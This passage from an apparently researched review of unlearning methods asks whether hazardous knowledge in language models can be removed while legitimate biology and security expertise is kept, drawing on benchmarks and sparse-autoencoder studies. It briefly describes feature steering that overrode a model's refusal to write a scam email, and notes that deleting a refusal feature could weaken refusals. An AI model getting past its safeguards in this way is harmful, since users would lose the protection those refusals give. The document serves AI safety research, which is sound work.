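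The same paper shows that a correlation with overlap is hard to interpret because its direction can depend on the unlearning method. Before unlearning, the models recalled highly connected facts more easily, with average correlations of about 0.39 to 0.51. After an unlearning method called WHP, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model, it was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, so more connected facts were less likely to survive. The paper attributes this to gradient ascent repeatedly disturbing the weights that those facts shared with others in the forget set.

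Measures of activations and the firing rates of SAE features describe what is present in a model when it reads a text, but they don't establish that the model uses it. Two subjects can share a direction that plays no part in answering questions about either, and the part of the representation that does matter may be too small to show up in a measure dominated by grammar and topic. Gradient measures come closer to causal use because they predict the effect of changing the weights, though only by a very small amount. Pruning and steering test larger changes directly, but they need controls because a change that damages both subjects could have broken something general, such as the ability to write coherent text. Wybitul and colleagues tested the role of overlap most directly, by varying it through training while holding the texts and unlearning methods fixed. They acknowledge that their training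 procedure may also have changed other properties of the models.

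## The view that danger and expertise are one body of knowledge

According to the first of the four views, a language model has no separate store of dangerous knowledge that a developer could remove. Knowledge of how viruses spread, or how programs fail, already includes most of what a model needs to produce a harmful answer. Whether the answer is harmful depends mainly on how someone uses it.

### Why a model might store them together

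The usual argument for this view is based on how language models are trained. A model learns by predicting the next token, and the training task doesn't label passages by what their readers intend to do. Papers on vaccine design and papers on transmissibility share mechanisms and vocabulary. If a fact helps predict both kinds of paper, storing it twice would use more of the model's limited capacity without improving its predictions. That is some reason to expect the model to learn the fact once and reuse it.

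A single substance can belong to both subjects. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built an unlearning benchmark called BLUR, imagine a model that has unlearned how to make and use bioweapons. A user asks it whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a possible weapon, so they consider it ambiguous whether the question belongs with the material to forget or the material to keep. Answering the question wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but both a good answer and misuse of the toxin depend on knowing what it does to nerves.

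Li and colleagues think most computer security knowledge serves both attack and defence. Their example is anomaly detection, the spotting of unusual activity on a network. Progress there could help a power company detect an intrusion, but it could also help an intruder pass for an ordinary user.

Supporters sometimes overstate this argument. Distinguishing hazardous passages from ordinary ones improves a model's predictions wherever the two continue differently. The argument therefore implies that a model will share whatever the two subjects have in common, but it doesn't establish how much knowledge is specific to the hazardous subject. Li and colleagues expect more of this hazard-specific knowledge in biology than in security. They suggest that a developer could remove knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes, for instance, without much loss to general biology or to work on countermeasures.

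### General skill applied to a harmful end

Some harmful ability may not come from hazardous texts. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its computer security abilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a general-purpose model that performs strongly overall but is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had not trained it on such tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report on the launch. The skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. According to Anthropic, the improvements that made the model better at fixing software flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

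If that is right, a developer could not have prevented the hacking ability by removing hacking training, because there was none. But this explanation was offered after the fact and doesn't come from an experiment. A proper test would compare Mythos Preview with a similar model whose training data contained no security material. Even without training on security tasks, the model could still have read about security, since public code and web text are full of vulnerability reports. It may have learned many facts about attacks this way and become able to use them only once its general skills improved. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers and defenders use the same skills, but weaker evidence that they need the same facts.

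Three months later, the same model did work that was both an attack and legitimate research. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack.

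HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could mount an attack, but they had not established whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model surveyed the published literature, worked on the mathematics and ran computational experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to exploit it. The researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

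For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to reach their intended security, which would have removed much of the scheme's appeal.

None of this was misconduct, because cryptographers publish proposed schemes so that others will try to break them, and routinely attack weakened versions of established ciphers to estimate how strong the full ones are. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day. Some of them work at Leiden University, whose *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the finding as a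 sign of both AI's promise and the difficulty of future-proof security.

If HAWK had been in use and the finder had kept the attack secret, the same mathematics and code could have been used to forge signatures. Whether the attack does harm depends on whether anyone relies on the scheme and whom the finder tells, not on the mathematics of lattices. A model that could not find this attack would also be a poor reviewer of signature schemes, so it is hard to see what a developer could remove to prevent forgery without also weakening the model's ability to review them.

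HAWK is close to an ideal example for this view, however, because attacking a scheme is the accepted way to test it in cryptography. It would be much harder to argue that every step towards a more dangerous pathogen is also a routine step in developing a vaccine. The case shows that two tasks can require the same ability, which is a reason to expect shared representations, but no one examined the model's activations while it worked to check for them.

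### What RMU did to neighbouring subjects

The side effects of RMU provided early experimental support for this view. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B in 2024, overall accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, but accuracy on the subjects closest to the hazard fell much further. The last column shows the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost, where chance is 25%.

| Test | Before | After | Above-chance accuracy lost |
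|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4% | 25.9% | 97% |
| College biology (MMLU) | 68.1% | 63.2% | 11% |
| Hazardous security (WMDP) | 44.0% | 28.2% | 83% |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 65% | 45% | 50% |

RMU was meant to remove hazardous knowledge, but it damaged ordinary virology more. Afterward, the model scored at chance on introductory questions about viruses and slightly above chance on the hazardous ones. It also lost half of its above-chance accuracy on computer security. On college biology, it got only seven fewer of the 144 questions right, a drop that could be noise. So if hazardous knowledge and legitimate biology are one body of knowledge, that body includes virology but not biology as a whole.

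RMU's predecessor gave a similar pattern on Yi-34B, a model about five times as large as Zephyr-7B. Virology scores fell from 56.6% to 27.7% and computer security from 84% to 46%, while college biology fell only from 88.2% to 81.9%. Three other methods, tried on Zephyr-7B in the same early round, left virology at 40% or 41%, but they lowered college biology by 11 to 17 points and removed less of the hazardous knowledge. Every method lowered virology scores, but the damage to the rest of biology varied by method.

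Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove harmless subjects. When they removed international and professional law, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed high-school economics, accuracy on it fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, but accuracy on econometrics fell only about four points. These results make the virology figure less surprising, because they show that RMU can greatly reduce accuracy on a neighbouring subject even when the removed subject is harmless, though it can also leave a neighbouring subject mostly intact.

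The larger difficulty in interpreting these figures is RMU's Wikipedia retain set, which did little to protect knowledge of virology or security. Separating its effect from that of real overlap requires an experiment whose retain set covers topics closely related to the forget set.

### Hazardous and ordinary material in the same text

Hu and colleagues built BLUR because they thought existing benchmarks made unlearning methods look better than they were. In those benchmarks, the questions to forget and the questions to keep were largely unrelated, whereas real requests often mix the two. BLUR mixes them in two ways, using material from four earlier benchmarks, including WMDP.

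One test of unlearning puts two questions into a single prompt. For a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books, the prompt might ask what Harry sees in a magic mirror and then ask the name of a kingdom in a different series of novels. A model that had unlearned only the Harry Potter books would fail the first question and answer the second. The WMDP version of the test joins each hazardous question to one drawn at random from 713 college-level questions in seven subjects, such as astronomy and sociology. The unlearned models gave significantly less of the information they were supposed to keep when the question about it was paired with one on unlearned material than when it was asked alone.

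The other way is to keep the wording of an ordinary exam question but replace some of its wrong answers with terms common in the forget set. In one example, an abstract algebra question has the options 0, 4, 2 and 6, and the name of a viral enzyme replaces the 2. The correct answer doesn't change, and anyone who can do the algebra should find the question slightly easier. Yet after some unlearning methods were applied, models answered such questions wrongly or at random.

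BLUR is evidence that current methods are imprecise, but it gives the one-body view little support. Abstract algebra and coronavirus biology have very little in common, so shared knowledge can't explain why an enzyme's name in the prompt makes a model fail an algebra question. The methods seem to have taught the models to break down when certain words appear. A plausible reason in RMU's case is that RMU produces oversized activations on hazardous text, which attention can carry to every later token in the prompt. If so, part of what looks like entangled knowledge in other experiments may be a reaction to shared vocabulary.

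*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of constructed documents, each containing some facts that also appear in documents to be kept (the retain set) and some that appear only in documents to be forgotten (the forget set). It uses the standard definition of success, which is that an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. The model should therefore keep every shared fact and lose only what is unique to the forget set. The researchers tested nine unlearning methods on seven measures. The methods often removed the wording of the forgotten documents but were poor at separating shared facts from unique ones. Some erased information that the model should have kept, and others failed to remove what they were meant to.

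This matches what the one-body view predicts for facts that both sides use. But the documents in *DUSK* also contain unique facts, which a perfect method would remove. The definition of success is a bigger problem for removal than the scores are. If a hazardous ability consists entirely of facts and skills that legitimate texts also teach, as the HAWK attack arguably does, a model trained only on the legitimate texts would have the ability too. Unlearning could then fully meet the definition of success without reducing the danger.

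### ConceptGuard

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested unlearning with a closely matched retain set. They paired each harmful text with a legitimate one on the same concept and asked whether unlearning could remove the harmful text and spare the legitimate one. The released benchmark has 2,583 pairs, slightly fewer than the 2,595 that Ronchetti reports using, and covers 68 concepts. The most common are cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103).

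The team began with an existing collection of harmful prompts and harmful answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a general concept that has both good and bad uses, and the team removed topics with no benign use, such as explicit bioterrorism. GPT-5 then wrote a legitimate question on the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals users' data, and the legitimate question is how to protect such data on a network. Two annotators checked samples of the labels and the legitimate texts.

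The team first fine-tuned each model on both halves, so that it learned to give both the harmful and the legitimate answers. They then applied one of four unlearning methods to the harmful half while training the model to retain the legitimate half. The methods were gradient ascent, RMU, SimNPO (which penalises the model for finding the harmful answers likely) and UNDIAL (which trains the model on a version of its own predictions with the harmful words made less likely). They then asked each model harmful and legitimate questions, and had another language model, GPT-5.4, rate the answers to the harmful questions for harmfulness and the answers to the legitimate ones for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Separation is the average helpfulness minus the average harmfulness, a graded version of the compliance score that Ronchetti used.

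They also trained two models for comparison, both of which started from the original model and never learned the harmful answers. One learned only the legitimate half. The other learned the legitimate half together with brief refusals to all the harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
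| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Legitimate half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The best unlearning method, RMU, scored 0.31, half the 0.62 of the model that was not trained on the harmful half of the data. Surviving harmful answers account for 0.16 of the shortfall, and lost helpfulness accounts for 0.15. Gradient ascent removed harmful and helpful answers together, as the one-body view would predict, but RMU removed about two-thirds of the harmfulness that the model showed after fine-tuning and only about an eighth of its helpfulness. In 2024, the same method had erased virology knowledge when its retain set was Wikipedia. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but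 the contrast suggests that some of the earlier damage came from the choice of retain set.

The gap between 0.31 and 0.43 doesn't show that refusal training does the same job better than unlearning, because the unlearning methods had to undo ten passes of training on harmful answers that the refusal-trained model had never learned. Kale and Harris call refusal training a reference, not a recommendation, because they did not test whether it removed any ability. The model trained on the legitimate half alone is a more informative comparison. Adding refusals to that training left harmfulness at 0.05, since the model was already declining nearly all the harmful requests, but cut helpfulness from 0.67 to 0.48. Kale and Harris take the drop as a sign that the model had begun to refuse some legitimate questions too. Legitimate and harmful requests on the same concept are evidently similar enough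 that even training a model to refuse the harmful ones affects how it answers the legitimate ones.

The other three models were versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. RMU's separation on them rose with size, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53. Part of that rise was already present in the untouched models, which scored 0.22, 0.27 and 0.38, but RMU's lead over them also grew. SimNPO's separation stopped improving at 0.41. Kale and Harris trained their comparison models only for Llama and the smallest Qwen, so it is unclear how close 0.53 is to the best a 32-billion-parameter model could do.

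Separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. The methods differed in overall performance, with gradient ascent near the bottom everywhere, but largely the same concepts were easy or hard for all of them. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, and automation was among the three worst. On the smallest Qwen model, all four methods did best on anonymity and social media, and worst on robotics and surveillance.

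This agreement between methods suggests that something in the model itself, and not just a crude algorithm, makes some concepts hard to split, as the one-body view requires. However, the ranking did not carry over from one model to another. Automation was among the worst three concepts on Llama but among the best three on the small Qwen model for three of the four methods. If the good and bad uses of automation were inseparable by nature, they should have been hard to separate in both models. ConceptGuard therefore fits poorly with the strongest version of the view, that entanglement comes with the subject matter. The results fit better if entanglement depends on how a particular model learned the subject.

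Several features of the benchmark limit what it can show about hazardous knowledge. The models learned the harmful answers through brief fine-tuning, and material learned that way may be easier to remove than knowledge learned alongside related material throughout training. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the legitimate ones, so a method could tell them apart partly by style. The team made the test questions from the training answers, which means the scores partly reflect memorisation. The benchmark also leaves out catastrophic topics, and its harms are closer to fraud and disinformation than to pandemics.

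The pairs may also share less knowledge than they appear to. A typical answer about protecting data recommends layered defences and installing security patches promptly. Someone could give that advice without being able to write the script in the other half of the pair. A stricter test would use legitimate questions that only an expert in the hazardous subject could answer, such as how to confirm that a patch has fixed a particular vulnerability. The methods would probably do worse on those questions.

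The 0.62 score shows that a model of this size can be helpful on one side of a concept and nearly harmless on the other, so the lower scores can't be explained by the benchmark being impossible. But the score measures only behaviour. The training of the model that scored 0.62 left out only the harmful half of ConceptGuard. The model had already been through Llama's ordinary training on a vast amount of text, which surely included plenty about hacking and fraud, and had then been trained to refuse harmful requests. The original Llama already scored just 0.08 for harmfulness. The later model's good behaviour is therefore compatible with a single body of knowledge and a learned habit of not using it for certain requests.

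## The view that separate features or directions can be found

Researchers who hold this view accept that unlearning often damages related expertise, but they blame the methods. RMU pushes the whole activation on a hazardous passage towards a random vector, which disturbs everything the model represents there, including grammar and ordinary biology. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRISP* that an edit confined to a few relevant directions can be more precise and do less damage.

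Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer one way to find such directions, because they split an activation $h$ into many features, each with a strength $a_j$ and a direction $d_j$. A passage on vaccine design and one on enhancing a pathogen might share features for viruses, proteins and laboratory work, and differ in only one or two others. A developer could then change the strength of one feature to a new value $v$ and leave the rest alone:

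$$h' = h + (v - a_j)\,d_j.$$

Intervening on a feature can remove a hazard and spare legitimate expertise only if the feature is active on hazardous text but not on related legitimate text, and the model uses that feature to answer hazardous questions. Finding a feature that is active on hazardous text doesn't establish either condition.

### Security and weapons features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had room for about 34 million features. Besides the features for vulnerable code and biological weapons, the team found one that activates on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

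They also tested whether the model uses the security features. When they clamped the unsafe-code feature to five times its highest observed strength, the model wrote a short program with memory errors instead of the correct one it would normally write. Clamping the backdoor feature made it write a backdoor. These features therefore affect what the model does, rather than only correlating with certain texts.

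But the features don't separate attack from defence. The unsafe-code feature picks out a dual-use subject very precisely, firing both on vulnerable code and on abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. A reviewer has to recognise a flaw to fix it, and an attacker has to recognise it to exploit it, so a model without this feature would probably be worse at both fixing and exploiting flaws.

The biological weapons feature is even weaker evidence. Its example passages are general remarks, such as that biological agents are hard to detect. Histories of arms control contain many such remarks, so a feature that fires on them need not carry any technical knowledge. In the same part of the paper, the team steered the model with a feature for scam emails, and it wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have declined to write. This shows that a feature can override a refusal, but it doesn't show that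 the feature contains the knowledge used in the answer.

Some features for harmful content may support refusal. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the model's reply fires on many kinds of harmful text, from violence to credit-card theft. Deleting it might weaken the refusal without removing the model's knowledge of the chemistry.

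The catalogue of features is also incomplete. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but Templeton and colleagues thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to give it its own feature. Hazardous technical details are rare in ordinary text, so their features are likely to be among those missing. Templeton and colleagues listed as an open question which features have to be active for the model to give advice on producing such weapons.

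### Clamping features that fire on hazardous text

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to use features of this kind to remove knowledge from a model. They ran an SAE over the WMDP biology forget set and over WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and counted how often each feature fired in the two datasets. They discarded features that fired on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the forget set. Then, whenever one of the top features fired, they set its strength to a fixed negative number.

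They worked with two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, and began with a single feature in the first. It is active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutations and adaptation. In a WMDP question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people, the feature is active mainly on the correct answer. Clamping it to about −20 made the model choose a particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99, while its predictions on ordinary web text barely got worse. The model had answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, but failed in 19 of them after the clamp.

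The experiment shows that intervening on one feature can change the answer to a benchmark question without affecting answers about history or geography. But the feature concerns natural selection, which few people would consider hazardous knowledge and which much legitimate biology depends on. The experiment therefore does not show whether any feature is specific to hazardous knowledge.

It is also doubtful that the feature contained the knowledge. When the team set its strength to zero, which removes everything the feature adds to the activation, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. If the model had depended on this feature, that probability should have dropped. A negative clamp pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The highest strength the team recorded for the feature was 10.88, and even at that strength a clamp at −20 moves the activation nearly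 three times as far as setting it to zero would. A push that large could disrupt an answer that the model stores elsewhere.

Farrell and colleagues ran a control to test whether the directions of the selected features mattered. They used the features only as triggers and, when one fired, pushed the activation along the direction of another feature picked at random. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to predictions on web text, so the particular directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions could work as well as the selected ones. The features in that model seem to have served mainly to recognise biology, and a large push in an unrelated direction was then enough to spoil the answer. Farrell and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Arditi and Chughtai suggesting that RMU works partly in a similar way, by detecting hazardous prompts and then adding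 a large vector that overwrites the activation.

Clamping one feature affected only some of the WMDP questions, so Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it. This could lower accuracy on the hazardous questions about as far as RMU did, but it reduced accuracy more than RMU on four unrelated exam subjects: US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. It did less damage than RMU to predictions on web text. They judged the overall side effects to be similar to RMU's or larger, and concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve.

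Farrell and colleagues did not use ordinary biology to choose the features or to test for side effects. A feature for cells or genes would easily pass a filter based on Wikipedia, and if clamping it harmed the model's knowledge of genetics, the four exam subjects wouldn't reveal the damage. Farrell and colleagues are careful to claim only that side effects outside biology are small, but the dispute between the four views is about what happens within biology.

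### Intervening only on some prompts

Two groups tried to reduce the side effects by intervening less often. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues also chose their features more carefully in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). They compared the WMDP biology forget set with the matching retain set of ordinary biology papers, and discarded features that fired on more than about one in 10,000 tokens in the retain set.

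They then tested two kinds of clamp on Gemma-2-2B. The first, Clamp Prime, works like the earlier method but ignores features that are only barely active. The second, Refusal Clamp, waits for a selected feature to fire and then changes a different one, whose automatically written label associates it with refusal. These are the best results for each method:

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General subjects (MMLU) |
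|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Clamp Prime needed only five features to bring accuracy on hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. Those features hardly ever fired on ordinary biology papers, which is better evidence of specificity than a comparison with Wikipedia. But the general score averages history, geography, human ageing and computer science, so it doesn't measure the effect on biology. Khoriaty and colleagues also acknowledge that their RMU models used Wikipedia as the retain set and may have learned to treat all biology as dangerous. They think this slightly inflates their method's advantage on subjects that touch on biology.

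Refusal Clamp removed the most, but it is the harder of the two to interpret as an edit to hazardous knowledge. The features for hazardous text only trigger the clamp, which then sets a feature related to refusal to a large negative value. This has no obvious connection with forgetting virology. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the model produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. The most likely explanation is that the clamp disrupts the model's processing whenever a prompt activates the trigger.

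Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made the decision to intervene for the prompt as a whole. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, selects features that are much more strongly active on the forget set than on WikiText. For a prompt $x$, it then calculates

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which a selected feature fires}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}.$$

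If selected features fire on 60 tokens of a 200-token prompt, $\rho$ is 0.3. When $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, the method clamps every selected feature to −500 on every token; otherwise it changes nothing. The team set the threshold so that 95% of the WikiText passages had a $\rho$ at or below it.

The researchers tested the method on gemma-2-2b-it, using only questions that the model originally answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. All scores therefore start at 100%. For each method, they reported the version that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of general accuracy.

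| Method | Hazardous biology | General (biology run) | Hazardous security | General (security run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Clamping on every prompt | 59.2% | 99.0% | 52.7% | 99.2% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 26.7% | 99.7% |

These numbers are impressive, but the general exam again left out the subjects that matter most. The biology run used history, geography, human ageing and computer science, and the security run replaced computer science with biology. Each run therefore tested a subject close to the hazard that the other run was removing. The results show that the share of active features can be used to distinguish a WMDP question from a history question. A classifier that read only the text could also do that, and its success would not be evidence of how the model stores knowledge.

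The most revealing version of the method used no forget set. The team searched Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features with automatically written descriptions, for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", and took the top twenty features for each. Many of the descriptions are little more than "genetics" or "encryption". The biology list includes features for gene expression, cellular functions and laboratory procedures, and the security list includes data encryption, data centres and government posts in national security. None of the twenty biology descriptions mentions weapons or making a pathogen more dangerous.

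Clamping these features nevertheless gave better results than RMU and the earlier clamping method. Muhamed and colleagues present this as a success for interpretable unlearning, and it is useful to be able to read what the method suppresses. But the result also means that a model can do badly on WMDP, and well on the accompanying general exam, because an intervention has suppressed biology as a whole. Automatic descriptions of features are crude, however, and features chosen by comparing two sets of text may be more specific than those found by a keyword search. The low WMDP score alone is not enough to establish whether the method suppressed hazardous knowledge specifically or biology in general.

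The team tested the method on closely related texts, though not on hazardous ones. They fine-tuned the model on BBC news articles, then used the method to remove what it had learned from some of them and keep the rest. The model's score on questions about the forgotten articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the kept ones fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. Evidently the method doesn't always need texts to differ in genre or broad subject. But different news stories report different events, so a model can lose the facts in one and keep those in another, whereas two lines of research on the same virus may rely on the same facts.

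### CRISP and the case for finer edits

Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who controls the model can turn the clamping off. CRISP instead uses SAE features to decide how to change the weights. Ashuach and colleagues compared the WMDP forget sets with their own subject-specific retain sets. They took the features whose firing counts differed most between the two, then kept those whose total activity on the forget set was at least three times their total on the retain set. A feature can therefore have up to a quarter of its combined activity on ordinary biology and still be a target.

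CRISP then fine-tunes the model with three objectives. The first lowers the strength of the selected features on forget text. The second keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the original model. The third does the same for twenty harmless explanations per subject, such as how vaccines work, so that the model can still write coherently about the subject. CRISP therefore trains the model to stop activating a feature in one kind of text while preserving its activations in another, rather than deleting the feature everywhere.

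The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In this table, "neighbouring" means high-school and college biology for the biology rows and high-school and college computer science for the security rows.

| Model and subject | Version | Hazardous (WMDP) | Neighbouring | General (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
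| Gemma, biology | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama, security | Original | 41.0% | 54% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 33.7% | 55% | 61.2% |
| | CRISP | 29.4% | 53% | 58.9% |
| Gemma, security | Original | 33.9% | 39% | 46.3% |
| | RMU | 28.7% | 36% | 44.8% |
| | CRISP | 27.3% | 38% | 46.3% |

CRISP's biology results are the best evidence that any SAE method has provided for the second view. On Llama, CRISP removed 86% of the model's above-chance accuracy on hazardous questions and only 5% of it on ordinary biology, while RMU removed 78% and 17%. On Gemma, CRISP removed slightly less hazardous knowledge than RMU, but the model lost only 3% of its above-chance accuracy on ordinary biology, compared with 21% under RMU. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings of each method, so poor tuning of RMU is unlikely to explain the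 gap. The comparison shows that at least some of the damage RMU does to ordinary biology knowledge is avoidable.

The table has no row for virology. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, accuracy on virology fell to chance, while accuracy on college biology stayed largely intact. CRISP's test of neighbouring knowledge therefore covers only the part of biology that even RMU, a cruder method, mostly preserved. The security rows have the same gap, since they test computer science but not computer security.

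The features that CRISP suppressed suggest that it would have impaired the models' knowledge of virology. Ashuach and colleagues describe these features as capturing harmful biosecurity concepts. In Llama, the ten most prominent at one layer include features for viral infections in mammals, immune responses, lymphoid tissue, shingles and yellow fever. In Gemma, they include one for vaccines and immunisation. These look like ordinary topics in a course on virology and immunology. The keyword screen on WMDP's biology retain set probably removed many ordinary papers on these topics, so a feature for vaccines can look specific to the hazard because papers that would also activate it are missing.

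The same problem affects the features that fired often on both sets. In Llama, most of these concerned formatting, programming or other matters unrelated to biology. Taken at face value, this would mean that expert virology and general biology share almost no biological features, which is hard to believe. Some of the descriptions are also unreliable. A Gemma feature labelled as describing flowers also fired on viral replication, and one labelled as describing financial crises also fired on poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that either the SAE blended several concepts into one feature or the automatic descriptions missed part of what the feature responds to.

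They made one check on harmless writing about the hazardous subject. They gave each model the openings of 100 sentences, on topics such as how antiviral drugs work, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the fluency of the continuations from 0 to 2. On Llama, the average fell from 1.24 to 0.77 after CRISP and to 0.56 after RMU. On Gemma, it fell from 1.07 to 0.92 after CRISP and to 0.76 after RMU. CRISP reduced fluency less than RMU on both models, but its drop of more than a third on Llama is a substantial side effect that the multiple-choice tests don't measure. A fluent answer can also be wrong, so the ratings don't establish how much knowledge the models kept.

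In security, the finer edits had a smaller advantage than in biology. On Llama, CRISP removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU but lost over two points of general accuracy, while RMU lost none. Across the full range of settings, all the methods reached similar trade-offs between forgetting and retention on that model. Gemma's original score was only nine points above chance, so there was little to remove. The neighbouring scores are based on about 100 questions, so a single answer changes a score by about one point. The contrast with biology fits Li and colleagues' expectation that less of the knowledge in security is specific to attackers, but weak models and a small test could also explain it.

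### Editing along directions that legitimate text leaves free

A developer might not need to identify the hazardous features. If legitimate queries use only some of the directions in a layer's input, it should be safe to edit how the layer processes the others. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, which Ronchetti proposed for dual-use subjects, is based on this idea.

The method finds the subspace that holds most of the activation energy for a set of legitimate queries. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the edited weights are

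$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of an activation that lies in the protected subspace. An activation entirely inside the subspace becomes zero at that step, so the layer's output does not change, whatever $\Delta W$ is. Real queries lie mostly but not entirely inside it, and the threshold limits how much of their average energy the edit can act on. At the 95% threshold, the edit can act on at most 5% of the average energy of the queries used to build the subspace.

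Ronchetti tested two ways to choose $\Delta W$, both of which keep the edit outside the protected subspace. Projected LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights by gradient ascent on WMDP's security passages. Closed-Form Weight Surgery needs no training, because it calculates the leading directions of the hazardous activations and subtracts the layer's response to them. Ronchetti describes *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025), by Sondej and Yang, as a related method that also projects edits away from retained activations. Ronchetti says that it and similar methods don't deal with closely matched dual-use pairs because they rely on generic retained text or on set refusals. Ronchetti instead built the protected subspace from the legitimate half of ConceptGuard.

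In the last quarter of each model's layers, the legitimate queries filled an average of only 8.0% of the dimensions entering the attention output, at the 95% threshold. Ronchetti concludes that protecting those dimensions leaves plenty of room for unlearning. But the 8.0% figure comes from 100 queries, and the share grows with the number of queries. In the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, it rose from 16.0% with 100 queries to 26.6% with 500. At a 99% threshold, 500 queries filled 59%. The unlearning runs used 2,076 queries, so the protected share was probably well above 8%.

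Even if 92% of the dimensions are free, the hazardous knowledge may not be represented in them. For example, if questions about defending a network and questions about attacking it both use the same eight directions out of a hundred, changing how the layer treats the other 92 would affect neither kind of question. Testing whether the hazardous knowledge lies in the free dimensions would require measuring how much of the energy of the hazardous activations falls outside the protected subspace, and comparing that with the share for new legitimate queries.

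The unlearning results are a more direct test. The table gives scores before and after Projected LoRA at the 95% threshold. Separation is the rate at which a model complies with legitimate ConceptGuard queries minus its rate of compliance with the paired harmful ones.

| Model | Hazardous security (WMDP) | General (MMLU) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 0.69 → 0.77 |
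| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 0.77 → 0.96 |
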